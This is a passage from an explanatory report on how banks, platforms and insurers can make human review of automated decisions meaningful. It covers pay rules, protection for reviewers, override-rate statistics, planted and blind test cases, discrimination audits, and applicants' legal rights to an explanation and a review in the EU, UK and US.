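*A second reviewer* is a poorly supported safeguard. The New England branch managers didn't prevent the extra defaults, and the Swiss loan officers inflated their ratings when a colleague had to approve them. A second reviewer who sees only the first one's summary can't correct what it leaves out. One further up the hierarchy may not help the couple either, since Agarwal and Ben-David cite a finding by Liberti and Mian that more distant credit committees rely more on hard information. It is better to give the second reviewer the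 original documents and withhold the first reviewer's opinion until the second has formed their own.

*Hiding the customer's value* removes the information a reviewer would need to favour profitable customers. The analyst would see the couple's income, debts and payment history, but not their insurance policies, the expected profit from their future business or a note that they have been with the branch for thirty years. This is cheap, but the bank can't hide everything. An account history that helps predict repayment also shows how much money the customer has, and an adviser can still mention on the phone that the couple are important to the branch. Hiding their value would also remove the reason valued customers sometimes get a second look, so the bank would need a referral rule for everyone. None of the lending studies tested this measure.

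### Legal limits on pay

The European Union's new consumer credit directive, adopted in 2023, regulates how lenders pay their staff. A lender's pay policy must not encourage more risk than the lender tolerates. It must also include measures against conflicts of interest, in particular making pay "not contingent on the number or proportion of accepted applications for credit". According to Global Relay, a compliance company, this part concerns staff who assess creditworthiness. Where a lender gives advice, the advisers' pay must not depend on sales targets or prevent them from acting in the consumer's best interest. Member states may also ban commissions from lenders to credit intermediaries. National laws were due by 20 November 2025 and the rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*.

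For mortgages, the European Union's *Directive 2014/17/EU* (2014) has a similar rule on the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness.

The consumer rule clearly forbids paying an analyst for each approval but is less clear about a bonus for the total amount lent. Such a bonus isn't literally based on the number of accepted applications, but it grows with each one, so a regulator could object to it as a conflict of interest. The general duty on conflicts of interest may also cover a target for keeping customers. A target for files closed per day discourages investigation, but the wording quoted above doesn't forbid it because the target creates no preference for approval.

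The rule could also miss staff who enter data into the software, such as the officers at the European bank with the manipulated scorecard. The result depended heavily on what those officers typed, but a bank could argue that such staff only collect data while the system assesses creditworthiness. If that argument were accepted, the bank could pay them by volume even though they could manipulate the outcome unseen.

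American law restricts a different kind of pay. Regulation Z bars lenders from basing the pay of mortgage loan originators, including loan officers and brokers, on a loan's terms, such as its interest rate. The World Bank's *Disparities in consumer credit* links the restrictions to concerns about lending practices and mentions federal enforcement against the abuse of officers' discretion over prices. The regulation still allows lenders to pay a fixed percentage of the amount lent, so an officer can't earn more by charging a customer a higher rate but can earn more by approving another loan or a larger one. The New England evidence suggests that this remaining incentive is a serious problem, though that evidence comes from business loans, which the regulation doesn't cover.

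The findings from New England and India support the European rule's premise that volume pay leads to more approvals. In New England, volume pay also led to more defaults. Neither study tested what happens when a law forbids volume pay. Banks might switch to salaries, or find informal ways to reward the same behaviour, such as promoting the officers who lend most.

### Protecting reviewers who override

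The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, goes beyond pay. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee decisions that automated systems take or support. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they carry out these duties.

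This addresses the blame threshold directly, because it forbids some of the penalties that make reviewers afraid to override. "Other adverse treatment" could plausibly include withholding a bonus from a reviewer who overrode too many suspensions. A speed target that applies to all staff is harder to challenge, because it punishes slow work whatever the reviewer decides. The duty to provide enough staff may help more there.

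The protection may not cover every reviewer. It applies to people whom the platform charges with overseeing and evaluating automated decisions. The same article separately requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, but it does not expressly protect that person. Article 11 requires platforms to name a contact person who can explain decisions to workers. That person also needs competence, training and authority, but the article does not protect them from dismissal. A platform that gave these jobs to different people could argue that only those who oversee and evaluate automated decisions are protected.

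Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these articles and can impose fines up to the higher of the GDPR's two limits. A reviewer who loses their job after an override would more likely have to go to an employment court. Under the directive as adopted, if a driver shows facts suggesting that they were dismissed for using their rights under it, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't expressly extend this rule to reviewers, so they may have to prove the link to the override themselves. Bank analysts have less protection, because the AI Act requires their employer to give them authority and support but has no comparable clause against dismissing them for using that authority.

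## Testing whether discretion is real and fairly used

Better pay schemes and protection from dismissal give reviewers reasons to judge cases properly, but a bank still has to check whether they do. Its records can help show whether reviewers assess cases or merely confirm the algorithm's outputs, and whether sales or retention motives influence their overrides.

### What an override rate can show

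The override rate is the share of cases in which the decision departs from the algorithm's output. It depends on how often the algorithm is wrong (e) and on the shares of wrong outputs (c) and right outputs (f) that the reviewer overrides. The rate is ec + (1 − e)f, so very different reviewers can produce the same figure.

An override rate alone does not show how well reviewers correct an algorithm's errors. Suppose two banks each review 1,000 cases and override 20, a rate of 2 percent. At the first, the algorithm gets 20 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 19 of them and make one wrong override, which leaves two errors. At the second, the algorithm gets 200 cases wrong and reviewers correct 20, which leaves 180 errors. A high rate is also ambiguous, because careful reviewers may be correcting a poor algorithm or careless reviewers may be overriding a good one.

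Comparing override rates is more useful. If a bank distributes cases by rota, its reviewers should all get a similar mix. Say they override 4 percent of outputs on average, but one reviewer has confirmed 500 in a row. If that reviewer worked like the others, the chance of this would be 0.96⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 700 million. The bank should find out why, although the colleagues may be the ones overriding too readily. If the override rate drops in a month when caseloads double and the algorithm stays the same, that also suggests reviewers have stopped examining cases.

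The rate also depends on what the bank divides by. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, recommended separate rates for the two directions. The "high-side" rate, for adverse overrides, is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses. The "low-side" rate, for favourable overrides, is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom it approves. If 700 of 1,000 applicants pass the scorecard and reviewers refuse 14 of them, the adverse rate is 2 percent. If reviewers approve 30 of the other 300, the favourable rate is 10 percent. The overall rate is 4.4 percent.

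Some banks sent yellow cases, such as scores between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left them out of their override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and told banks to use the upper score as the cut-off. If analysts approve 60 of 100 applicants in this band, the banks' method counts no overrides and the OCC's counts 60 favourable ones. The OCC was right that somebody should check how such loans turn out. But the algorithm makes no recommendation in yellow cases, so an analyst who decides one is not disagreeing with it. A bank that wants to detect rubber-stamping should report these cases separately.

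### The 10 percent guideline and the written rules

Bankers have long shared a rule of thumb that examiners become suspicious when a lender overrides more than 10 percent of its scores. The trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) confirmed that this was "the word on the street", at least about the OCC, but warned that it was not in the written examination procedures. It advised lenders to start an audit when overrides reach 5 percent or even less, and to look for patterns by branch and by loan officer.

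The override rate is a poor standard because it depends on the method used to calculate it. The bank in the example has a rate of 2, 4.4 or 10 percent, depending on the method. A ceiling would also have no effect on a bank whose reviewers confirm every decision, which is what data protection regulators worry about. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks to set their own maximum rates. It accepted that a reasonable level depends on the product, on whether the scorecard supports or replaces human judgement, and on how recently the bank introduced the scorecard. It also warned that excessive overrides defeat the purpose of a scorecard.

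More usefully, the bulletin sorted overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow management's special rules for certain applications, informational overrides rely on facts the scorecard lacks, and intuitive overrides rely on "gut feeling". The bank was supposed to track how the loans in each category performed and phase out overrides that it could not show to be effective. Approving the couple with the severance pay would be an informational override, and if the bank recorded dozens like it, it could tell which field was missing from its form.

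The OCC withdrew this bulletin and its 2011 guidance on managing models in April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). It and two other agencies jointly issued a replacement, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement does not mention overrides. It also excludes purely rule-based software and generative AI, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. American banks can still use the 1997 methods, but the guidance no longer calls for them.

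Banks that use language-model agents therefore have to devise their own tests. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that banks need evidence of where a human check catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He adds that a check may be worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The article is an opinion piece by a vendor's executive and proposes no particular test.

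European rules are firmer. Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) covers banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they need. The version that applied in the United Kingdom in January 2024 requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who approves the override, to record each override, and to analyse how the loans performed, for each person responsible as well as for the bank as a whole. The numbers per person can be small. If a reviewer has 40 approved overrides with a true default risk of 5 percent, the expected number of defaults is two, but four or more will occur by chance about one time in seven.

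The Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, an online reference work, summarises the more detailed demands of European supervisors. Banks should record the size, reason, date and author of each override, preferably choosing the reason from a fixed list. They should also set a maximum override rate for each model and compare its predictions before and after overrides. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) shows that changes to a model's inputs count as overrides, as do changes to its outputs. Under this rule, a bank would have had to record many of the changes loan officers made when they retyped customers' debts until the loan passed.

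The supervisors wrote their rules to keep banks solvent. According to the Open Risk Manual, banks should limit how far an override can lower the estimated risk but not how far it can raise it, so a reviewer who keeps marking down sound applicants faces no such limit. The rules also apply to ratings rather than decisions. An analyst might leave the man's poor rating unchanged and still approve the couple's loan, which Article 172(3) doesn't clearly cover.

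### Planted cases

A bank can test whether reviewers notice errors by putting files with wrong outputs into their normal queue. It can take an old application whose right answer it knows, change the identifying details and attach the wrong light. To test whether reviewers use soft information, it could attach a red light to an application from someone without income whose documents include a severance agreement and a letter confirming a sufficient pension. A reviewer who opens the documents and does the sums should override the light.

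Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 percent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), about 6.9 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 46 to 74 percent. The bank can conclude that its reviewers are neither confirming everything nor catching nearly everything, but it can't be sure that they catch more than half. If another team catches 35 of 50, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 9 points lower to 29 points higher than the first team's, so the bank can't tell which team is better. Testing four times as many cases would halve the width of these intervals. The intervals also assume that the results are independent, which is doubtful if a few reviewers handled most of the files.

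The bank also has to plant correct outputs, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the same reviewers also see 50 correct outputs and override five, or 10 percent. In real work, where perhaps 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, they would fix 60 errors and introduce 90 new ones. Their decisions would then be worse than the algorithm's own, despite the 60 percent catch rate. The 10 percent estimate is rough, with an interval from about 2 to 18 percent, or 15 to 165 new errors. Since most real outputs are correct, the bank should plant more correct outputs than wrong ones.

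The difficulty of the planted errors matters as much as their number. They should resemble the errors the system really makes, such as overlooking a relevant circumstance in the case of the German banks' rules. A machine-learning model's errors are often subtler, and a bank that reverses one of the model's confident outputs will create an error that is too easy to spot. Any attentive reviewer will catch a red light on a millionaire with no debts, so a high catch rate on such files would be weak evidence that reviewers catch real errors.

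Somebody also has to answer if a reviewer phones the applicant in a planted file, or the test will penalise the best reviewers. The bank should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when. It should stop each planted file before it triggers a payment or enters the lending statistics. Planted files take time from real applicants, so the bank should include them when it calculates how many cases a reviewer can handle.

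### Blind second review

Planted errors are only as realistic as their writers can make them. The blind checks suggested for appraising reviewers use real cases instead. To test for rubber-stamping, the bank must also hide the algorithm's output from the second reviewer and give that reviewer the same chance the first had to question the applicant.

Suppose the second reviewers decide 400 cases and disagree with the algorithm in 40. The first reviewers overrode only eight of those 40 outputs, which suggests that they confirm the algorithm's outputs too often. But the second reviewers may be wrong, so the bank sends the 40 files to a third specialist, who is also blind. The third specialist agrees with the second reviewers in 25 cases, and the first reviewers had overridden the algorithm in seven of these. They left unchanged the other 18 outputs, which two independent specialists would have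 changed. Those 18 may not all be wrong, because two people trained at the same bank may share a prejudice.

The most direct way to measure how much an algorithm's output influences reviewers is to vary it. In an exercise with old files, half the reviewers could see a file with a green light and half the same file with a red one. If 85 percent approve it under green and 30 percent under red, the light alone moved the approval rate by 55 points. Some influence is reasonable, since a good algorithm's output is evidence about the applicant. But it is a bad sign if the light still moves decisions when the file contains evidence that settles the question, such as a pension letter.

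Lee and colleagues varied the scores of real applicants in their university admissions experiment. This was defensible because the two models they used were about equally accurate. A bank should not show reviewers a deliberately wrong output about a real person unless the bank prevents the resulting decision from taking effect.

### Review times

Time records can prove that a review did not happen, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials. A bank can set a minimum review time by timing how long a competent reviewer needs to open and read the essential documents. Decisions made in less time were not assessments, regardless of what the reviewer wrote.

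Long review times prove much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch. It helps to record which documents the reviewer opened before deciding. If the pension letter was in the file and the reviewer confirmed the refusal without opening it, the letter can't have affected the decision. But opening the letter doesn't prove that it did, since that takes only one click.

Average review times can also mislead. A reviewer who confirms 95 cases in ten seconds each and spends 40 minutes on each of the other five averages about two minutes per case, which looks like steady work. This may be sensible if the reviewer picked the five for good reasons, or it may mean that only customers who complained received any attention. Blind review of some of the quick confirmations would show which explanation is right.

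### When refused applicants have no outcome

A bank can check reviewers' decisions to approve applicants the scorecard rejected by seeing how those loans perform. Loans just above the cut-off are a fairer comparison than the bank's loans as a whole, because the bank has already accepted that level of risk. Applicants below the cut-off are riskier on average, so even well-chosen overrides may default more often than the bank's other loans. Compliance Action was therefore too quick to argue that a disproportionate number of scorecard-rejected loans in collection would prove that the system was working and the loan officer was not.

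Refused applicants leave no repayment record. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants with a green light, and 36 of the 900 approved borrowers default. The reviewers may have turned away 100 customers who would have repaid, or saved the bank €360,000 by refusing 100 who would have defaulted at a loss of €3,600 each. The bank's repayment data fit both cases. A low default rate among approved loans therefore can't show that a reviewer judges well, since refusing every doubtful applicant would also produce one.

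One remedy is to approve some of these applicants at random. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, recommends this for lenders with many adverse overrides. If the bank approves 30 of the 100 at random and nine default, the group's estimated default risk is 30 percent, with an interval from about 14 to 46 percent. A bank that earns €400 on each repaid loan breaks even at 10 percent, so on average the reviewers were right to refuse. The trial costs the bank about €24,000, and nine people default. Small loans and lenient collection would limit the harm.

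Random approval is harder to justify for applicants whom both the algorithm and the reviewer rejected. A bank could restrict it to applicants close to the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about those further away, who might include the couple, since their form shows no income.

When cases reach reviewers at random or nearly so, as at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied, comparing the reviewers can partly replace such a trial. The table compares two invented reviewers, each with 1,000 similar applicants.

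| Result | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Defaults | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| Default rate | 6% | 4% | 20% |

The lenient reviewer's extra 100 approvals brought 20 extra defaults, so those marginal borrowers had a default risk of about 20 percent. That is twice the break-even level, even though the reviewer's overall rate of 6 percent looks acceptable. This estimate assumes that the lenient reviewer would have approved everyone the strict one did. If the two look for different things, the extra borrowers aren't a single identifiable group and the calculation fails. The estimate also needs more data, because chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 3 and 37 percent. And this method can't measure the default risk of applicants whom every reviewer refuses.

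The problem is smaller where people stay under observation whatever the reviewer decides. For example, American probation officers can override the risk category that a statistical tool assigns to someone under supervision, and that person can reoffend in any category. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examined 259,571 people under supervision and, according to its subtitle, found no "Improvements in Prediction". The category may still affect the outcome if closer supervision prevents an offence or makes it more likely to be discovered.

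### An audit for retention

A bank suspects that its reviewers favour profitable customers. It looks at 1,000 refusals recommended for high-value customers and 1,000 for other customers. Reviewers reversed 90 (9 percent) of the refusals for high-value customers and 30 (3 percent) of the others. The bank then takes a random 500 files from each group, removes everything that shows what the customer is worth to the bank, and gives them to blind reviewers. They find a reversal warranted in 15 files (3 percent) from each group.

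The 6-point gap has an interval from about 4 to 8 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it. If 3 percent is the right rate, only 30 of the 1,000 high-value customers deserved a reversal, and at least 60 of the 90 who got one did not deserve it. With sampling error, the warranted share could be as high as 4.5 percent, but at least 45 reversals would still be unwarranted.

For the other customers, the two rates match, but the reviewers may not have reversed the right refusals. They might have reversed 30, of which only 15 were wrong, and missed 15 other wrong refusals. The bank has to compare the decisions file by file before it can conclude that this group is treated fairly.

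The audit shows that reviewers treat high-value customers more generously than the blind reviewers would, but it doesn't establish that a retention target is the reason. The table lists other explanations and ways the bank could test them.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Reviewers know relevant facts about long-standing customers that the blind reviewers didn't see | Put those facts in the blind file, without the customer's value, and repeat the review |
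| Advisers obtain more documents for valued customers by phone | Let the blind reviewers make the same calls |
| More high-value customers are just below the cut-off, and the blind reviewers were too strict about close cases | Compare customers with similar scores, and give the blind reviewers the bank's actual standard |
| Management's policy allows for a customer's other business | Read the policy and the written reasons |

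The first two explanations are the most serious, because hiding a customer's value can also hide soft information. Thirty years of account history may show how a couple handled earlier gaps in their income. If the blind file leaves that out, auditors will mistake a decision based on that history for favouritism. But extra attention alone can't explain the gap, because if reviewers were only finding more real errors for valued customers, a blind reviewer with the same information would find them too.

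A randomised trial would separate these explanations better. For the next few months, the bank could hide customer value from its reviewers for a randomly chosen half of customers and leave all other information in place. If the gap closes for that half, seeing the value caused it; otherwise, the reviewers are responding to something else. To separate the effect of the target from a general wish to please important people, the bank could then suspend the target for some reviewers. It could also check whether reversals bunch before the target date, as approvals did among the New England loan officers on a volume bonus.

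If the trial confirms that value drives reversals, the bank should permanently hide it from reviewers and re-examine the 90 loans, since some of those customers may have debts they can't afford. Using a quota to cut the high-value reversal rate to 3 percent would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by refusing customers who deserved a reversal.

American bank examiners would judge the same gap by a different standard. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for examiners, tells them what to do when a bank defends an unequal decision by pointing to a "customer relationship". They should ask for proof that such relationships also helped applicants from legally protected groups, and that the lack of one counted against applicants outside those groups. The handbook also says that a loan to an otherwise unqualified celebrity, or to a relative of an important customer, may not be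 illegal discrimination. A bank could therefore pass this examination while favouring its wealthy customers, as long as it did so regardless of race, sex and the other protected characteristics.

### Discretion and discrimination

Retention is only one motive that can make overrides unequal. Researchers can link US mortgage applications to the individual loan officers who handled them, because federal law requires the officers to register. In a summary for the World Bank, Erica Jiang, Yeonjoon Lee and Will Shuo Liu report that they inferred officers' races from their names. They compared officers' decisions while accounting for borrower and loan characteristics, and for differences between lenders, counties and months. Individual officers still differed in how often they refused applicants and in the interest rates on the loans they approved.

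Minority applicants were 1.6 percent less likely to be refused by a minority officer than by a white one. The difference was 4.2 percent for Asian applicants with an Asian officer and 1.8 percent for Hispanic applicants with a Hispanic officer. The effect was larger for borrowers with lower incomes. The World Bank summary doesn't state whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the refusal rate. If lenders refuse 20 percent of applicants, a 1.6 percent difference could mean 1.6 percentage points or only about a third of a point. Within the same lender and county, minority officers also made 23.1 percent more loans to minority borrowers than white officers did over half a year.

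These results don't establish prejudice. An officer who shares an applicant's language or background may learn more soft information or help the applicant complete the file. Applicants may also choose their officer, which could explain part of the larger number of loans. Whatever the cause, an applicant's chances depended on which officer handled the file, and white officers are heavily overrepresented.

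Automated underwriting systems, which give lenders a recommendation on a mortgage, changed this pattern. With these systems, white officers made more loans to minority borrowers, while minority borrowers gained less from having a minority officer. Jiang and her co-authors conclude that the first effect outweighs the second because most officers are white. Counties where lenders used the systems more also had smaller racial gaps in refusals, but those counties may differ in other ways that explain the smaller gaps.

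Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), compare human decisions with the recommendations of government automated underwriting systems that don't take race into account. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average, and such observable risk factors explained most of the difference in refusals. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the recommendations helped the researchers show that at least part of it was due to risk factors they could not observe directly. They conclude that unequal treatment played a smaller role in recent refusals than earlier research had suggested.

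The two studies are compatible, because officers can differ from one another even when the average gap is small, and officers have some discretion in both studies. The race-blind systems also approved minority applicants less often, so a lender whose staff never overrode them would still have had a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues' study of child welfare call screeners shows that overrides do not always widen such gaps.

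Cases about discretion over prices are clearer, though they were settled rather than tried. The law firm Howard & Howard lists several in which American authorities accused lenders of charging minority borrowers more. National City Bank settled for $35 million in 2013 after letting loan officers and brokers set interest rates and fees that differed from the price implied by the borrower's credit factors. The car lender Ally settled for $98 million in the same month over mark-ups it let dealers add. According to Howard & Howard, Ally had neither monitored the mark-ups for discrimination nor required dealers to document them.

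Howard & Howard advises banks to document and monitor every exception to their lending policies. This is better than the firm's other advice, to remove the word "discretion" from those policies, because deleting the word would not stop anyone from exercising discretion.

The OCC handbook describes how to test whether overrides are fair. Examiners first check whether reviewers override outputs at similar rates for protected groups and the comparison group, then look at individual files. If a bank approved a white applicant with a score of 185, below the cut-off of 200, because the applicant had a stable job, examiners look for Black applicants who were refused despite scoring at least 185 and having stable jobs. For adverse overrides, where the bank refuses someone who met the cut-off, they reverse the search. Warning signs include frequent use of "other" as a reason and a long list of permitted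 reasons with no guidance on their weight. Examiners should also be sceptical of a "gut feeling" and ask what specific fact prompted it. The German bank that refuses good applications because an employee has a bad feeling would need to identify such a fact.

In July 2025 the OCC removed the handbook's references to disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. The handbook still covers unequal overrides, because they concern how a bank treats similar applicants.

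Even a perfect comparison of overrides misses help that an applicant receives before the algorithm runs. An adviser might suggest that one customer list a partner's income and let another submit a form that is bound to fail. Both outputs look correct, so no reviewer overrides them. The OCC handbook therefore tells examiners to compare 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. The examiners check whether staff described the applicants' finances in the same way and offered both groups the same help. A bank could run the same comparison for high-value and other customers.

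## What the affected person can demand and what it yields

A bank that audits its refusals may discover in a year or two that its software mishandles severance pay, but the man it turned down last week needs a quicker remedy. He has to find out that software was involved and why it rejected him, tell the bank about his pension, and get a person to review the application. If the bank still refuses, he can complain to an outside body.

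### An explanation he can use

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets him ask the bank whether it makes automated decisions about him. If it does, he can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for him. The Court of Justice of the EU settled what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

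An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The EU judges put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets her tell which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step does that. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect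 a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

For the man with the severance pay, such an explanation might read, "With a monthly income of €1,800 instead of €0, you would have received the loan." This tells him that the bank counted him as having no income, so he can reply with the pension letter. It works because the missing fact, his pension, is closely related to the income field on the form. An explanation of the software's logic covers only the data the software used, which does not include soft information. An applicant rejected for having held their current job only a short time may not guess that savings would have made a difference. A bank could help by asking in every refusal letter whether the applicant has income, savings or an upcoming change that the form left out.

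British law imposes a similar duty. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance, says a general privacy notice is not enough, because the person needs to know what happened in their own case. For a loan, that might mean the data the system processed, the period the data covered and the risk factors the system identified. When the lender announces the decision, it should also explain how to challenge it.

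### Stating his case

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that makes automated decisions because a contract requires them or the person has consented must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies instead on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the explanation as a means of exercising these rights, since people can't usefully contest a decision they don't understand.

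The British safeguards contain the same elements. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider the data the system used and any new evidence the person supplies. The organisation must act within a month, but can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. A three-month wait would use up nearly a third of the severance pay of a couple who had ten months of it.

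These rules entitle the man to have somebody read the pension letter, but not to a loan, since that person may conclude that the pension is too small.

### How a token reviewer can take these rights away

All of the rights above, apart from basic access to one's own data, depend on the decision being fully automated. If an employee takes a real part in the decision, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to a review. That is reasonable when the employee has examined the application properly. But a bank can have an employee approve refusals without examining them and then tell applicants that a person decided. A court would probably still treat those refusals as automated, but the applicant would have to suspect this and then spend time and money on a dispute about the bank's internal process.

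Suppose a bank fully automates its loan decisions and refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. It tells them they have a right to a review, 60 ask for one, and a careful reviewer corrects 30 errors. The bank then has an employee glance at every refusal before it goes out. The employee corrects five errors, but the bank stops mentioning the right to a review, so nobody asks for one. The bank can now claim that a human checks every refusal, but 25 fewer wrongly refused applicants get their loan than under full automation.

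Even applicants in this position can ask for the personal data the bank holds about them and have mistakes corrected. This rarely helps with soft information. The entry "no income" is accurate, so the man has nothing to correct.

The Romanian news site Financiarul (2026) reports that Valentin Ionescu, who heads Romania's Institute of Financial Studies, wants banks and insurers to explain refusals even when a program only flagged a risk and an employee made the decision. His statement doesn't change the law, but the EU has already gone further for consumer loans.

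The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the consumer credit directive that also restricts how lenders pay their staff, gives applicants a right to human intervention. Under Article 18, the right applies whenever a credit check "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", whether the light was red or yellow and however carefully an analyst read the file. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation, express a point of view, and request a review of both the credit check and the decision. The lender must also report a refusal without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must say so and explain how to contest the decision, so the man with the severance pay would no longer have to guess that software was involved.

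Platform workers have a comparable right under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive, which covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. A driver can ask for an explanation of such a decision. If the platform suspends the driver's account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the driver requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

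| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | Fully automated ones with significant effects | Explanation, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant ones without meaningful human involvement | The same, normally within a month |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | Credit decisions where the check involves automated processing | Explanation, a chance to respond, a review |
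| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Ones that an automated system takes or supports | Explanation, written reasons for serious decisions, a review within two weeks |

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap elsewhere by giving people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision, even if an employee made that decision. It gives them no right to a review, and it wouldn't help the couple if their bank's if-then software falls outside the Act. A British borrower and an EU insurance customer still depend mainly on rules that cover only fully automated decisions.

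### What the credit directive adds for the couple

Article 18 also gives the couple an argument about the substance of the credit check, because it requires the lender to consider income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The directive's examples of relevant information include "other sources of repayment" and financial assets. Severance pay in the bank and a pension with a fixed starting date fit that description well. If the couple apply together, the lender must assess their joint capacity to repay. A reviewer who only confirms that the man has no salary has therefore not carried out the check that Article 18 requires.

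Under the same article, the bank may lend only if the check indicates that the borrowers are likely to meet their obligations, so it cannot approve the loan out of kindness alone. In Germany this test is stricter than the old one. According to *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), a guide to the new rules from the German business site Mittelstand Cafe, a bank could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan unless it had serious doubts about the borrower, but now it needs a positive forecast. The couple should therefore send figures for the whole term of the loan, including the years after the severance pay has run out.

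Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different employee to carry it out. An analyst who reviews their own refusal has an obvious reason to confirm it. The directive also excludes mortgages and generally doesn't cover loans above €100,000, so it would not have helped the parents on leave whose case a colleague in processing rescued manually.

### Where borrowers can use it

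The new rules have applied since 20 November 2026, but a directive reaches most borrowers only through national law, and most member states were late to pass theirs. MLex's *EU tells more than 20 countries to apply consumer finance laws* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the European Commission gave more than 20 countries two months to respond. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists 23 countries that had not reported full transposition of the credit directive, all the member states except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

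At least three of the 23 have since caught up:

- *Germany* passed its law in May 2026. Mittelstand Cafe describes a new section of the Federal Data Protection Act that gives borrowers human intervention, an intelligible explanation and a review. If a refusal follows from a credit agency's report, the lender must also name the database and the kinds of data it consulted.
- *Austria* replaced its consumer credit act on 20 November, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). The newspaper article Heute's *EU ändert Kreditvergabe in Österreich ab sofort völlig* (2026) mentions an express right to have a person review an algorithm's credit decision.
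- *Ireland* brought in regulations that apply from the same day, as the law firm article Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains.

The Netherlands published a draft decree in December 2025 that included the right to human intervention, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*. Portugal was further behind, with no known draft according to ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026), an opinion piece from the months before the rules were due to apply. The piece points out that a borrower can't invoke the directive directly against a private lender. Portuguese courts can interpret existing national law in line with the directive, but they may do so inconsistently. Without a national law implementing the directive, the couple in Lisbon would again have to argue about whether their refusal was fully automated.

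### How many people ask, and how many win

Article 18 does not require lenders to publish how many customers request a review or how many succeed. American health insurers do report such numbers, so their appeals are the best available guide to what a right of review yields. The figures cover all refusals, whether made by a clinician, a set of rules or a machine-learning model, so they don't measure the errors of any particular system.

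KFF, an American health policy research organisation, analysed the insurers' reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025). Insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of the refusals (about 374,000), and 81.7 percent of those appeals (about 306,000) succeeded at least in part.

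Americans who buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov contest a far smaller share of refusals than Medicare Advantage patients do. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) found that customers appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims, and insurers changed their decision in 44 percent of the appeals. Many of these disputes are about bills for past treatment, whereas a Medicare Advantage patient who needs prior approval is still waiting for care and may have a doctor who will file the appeal. That may explain part of the difference in appeal rates.

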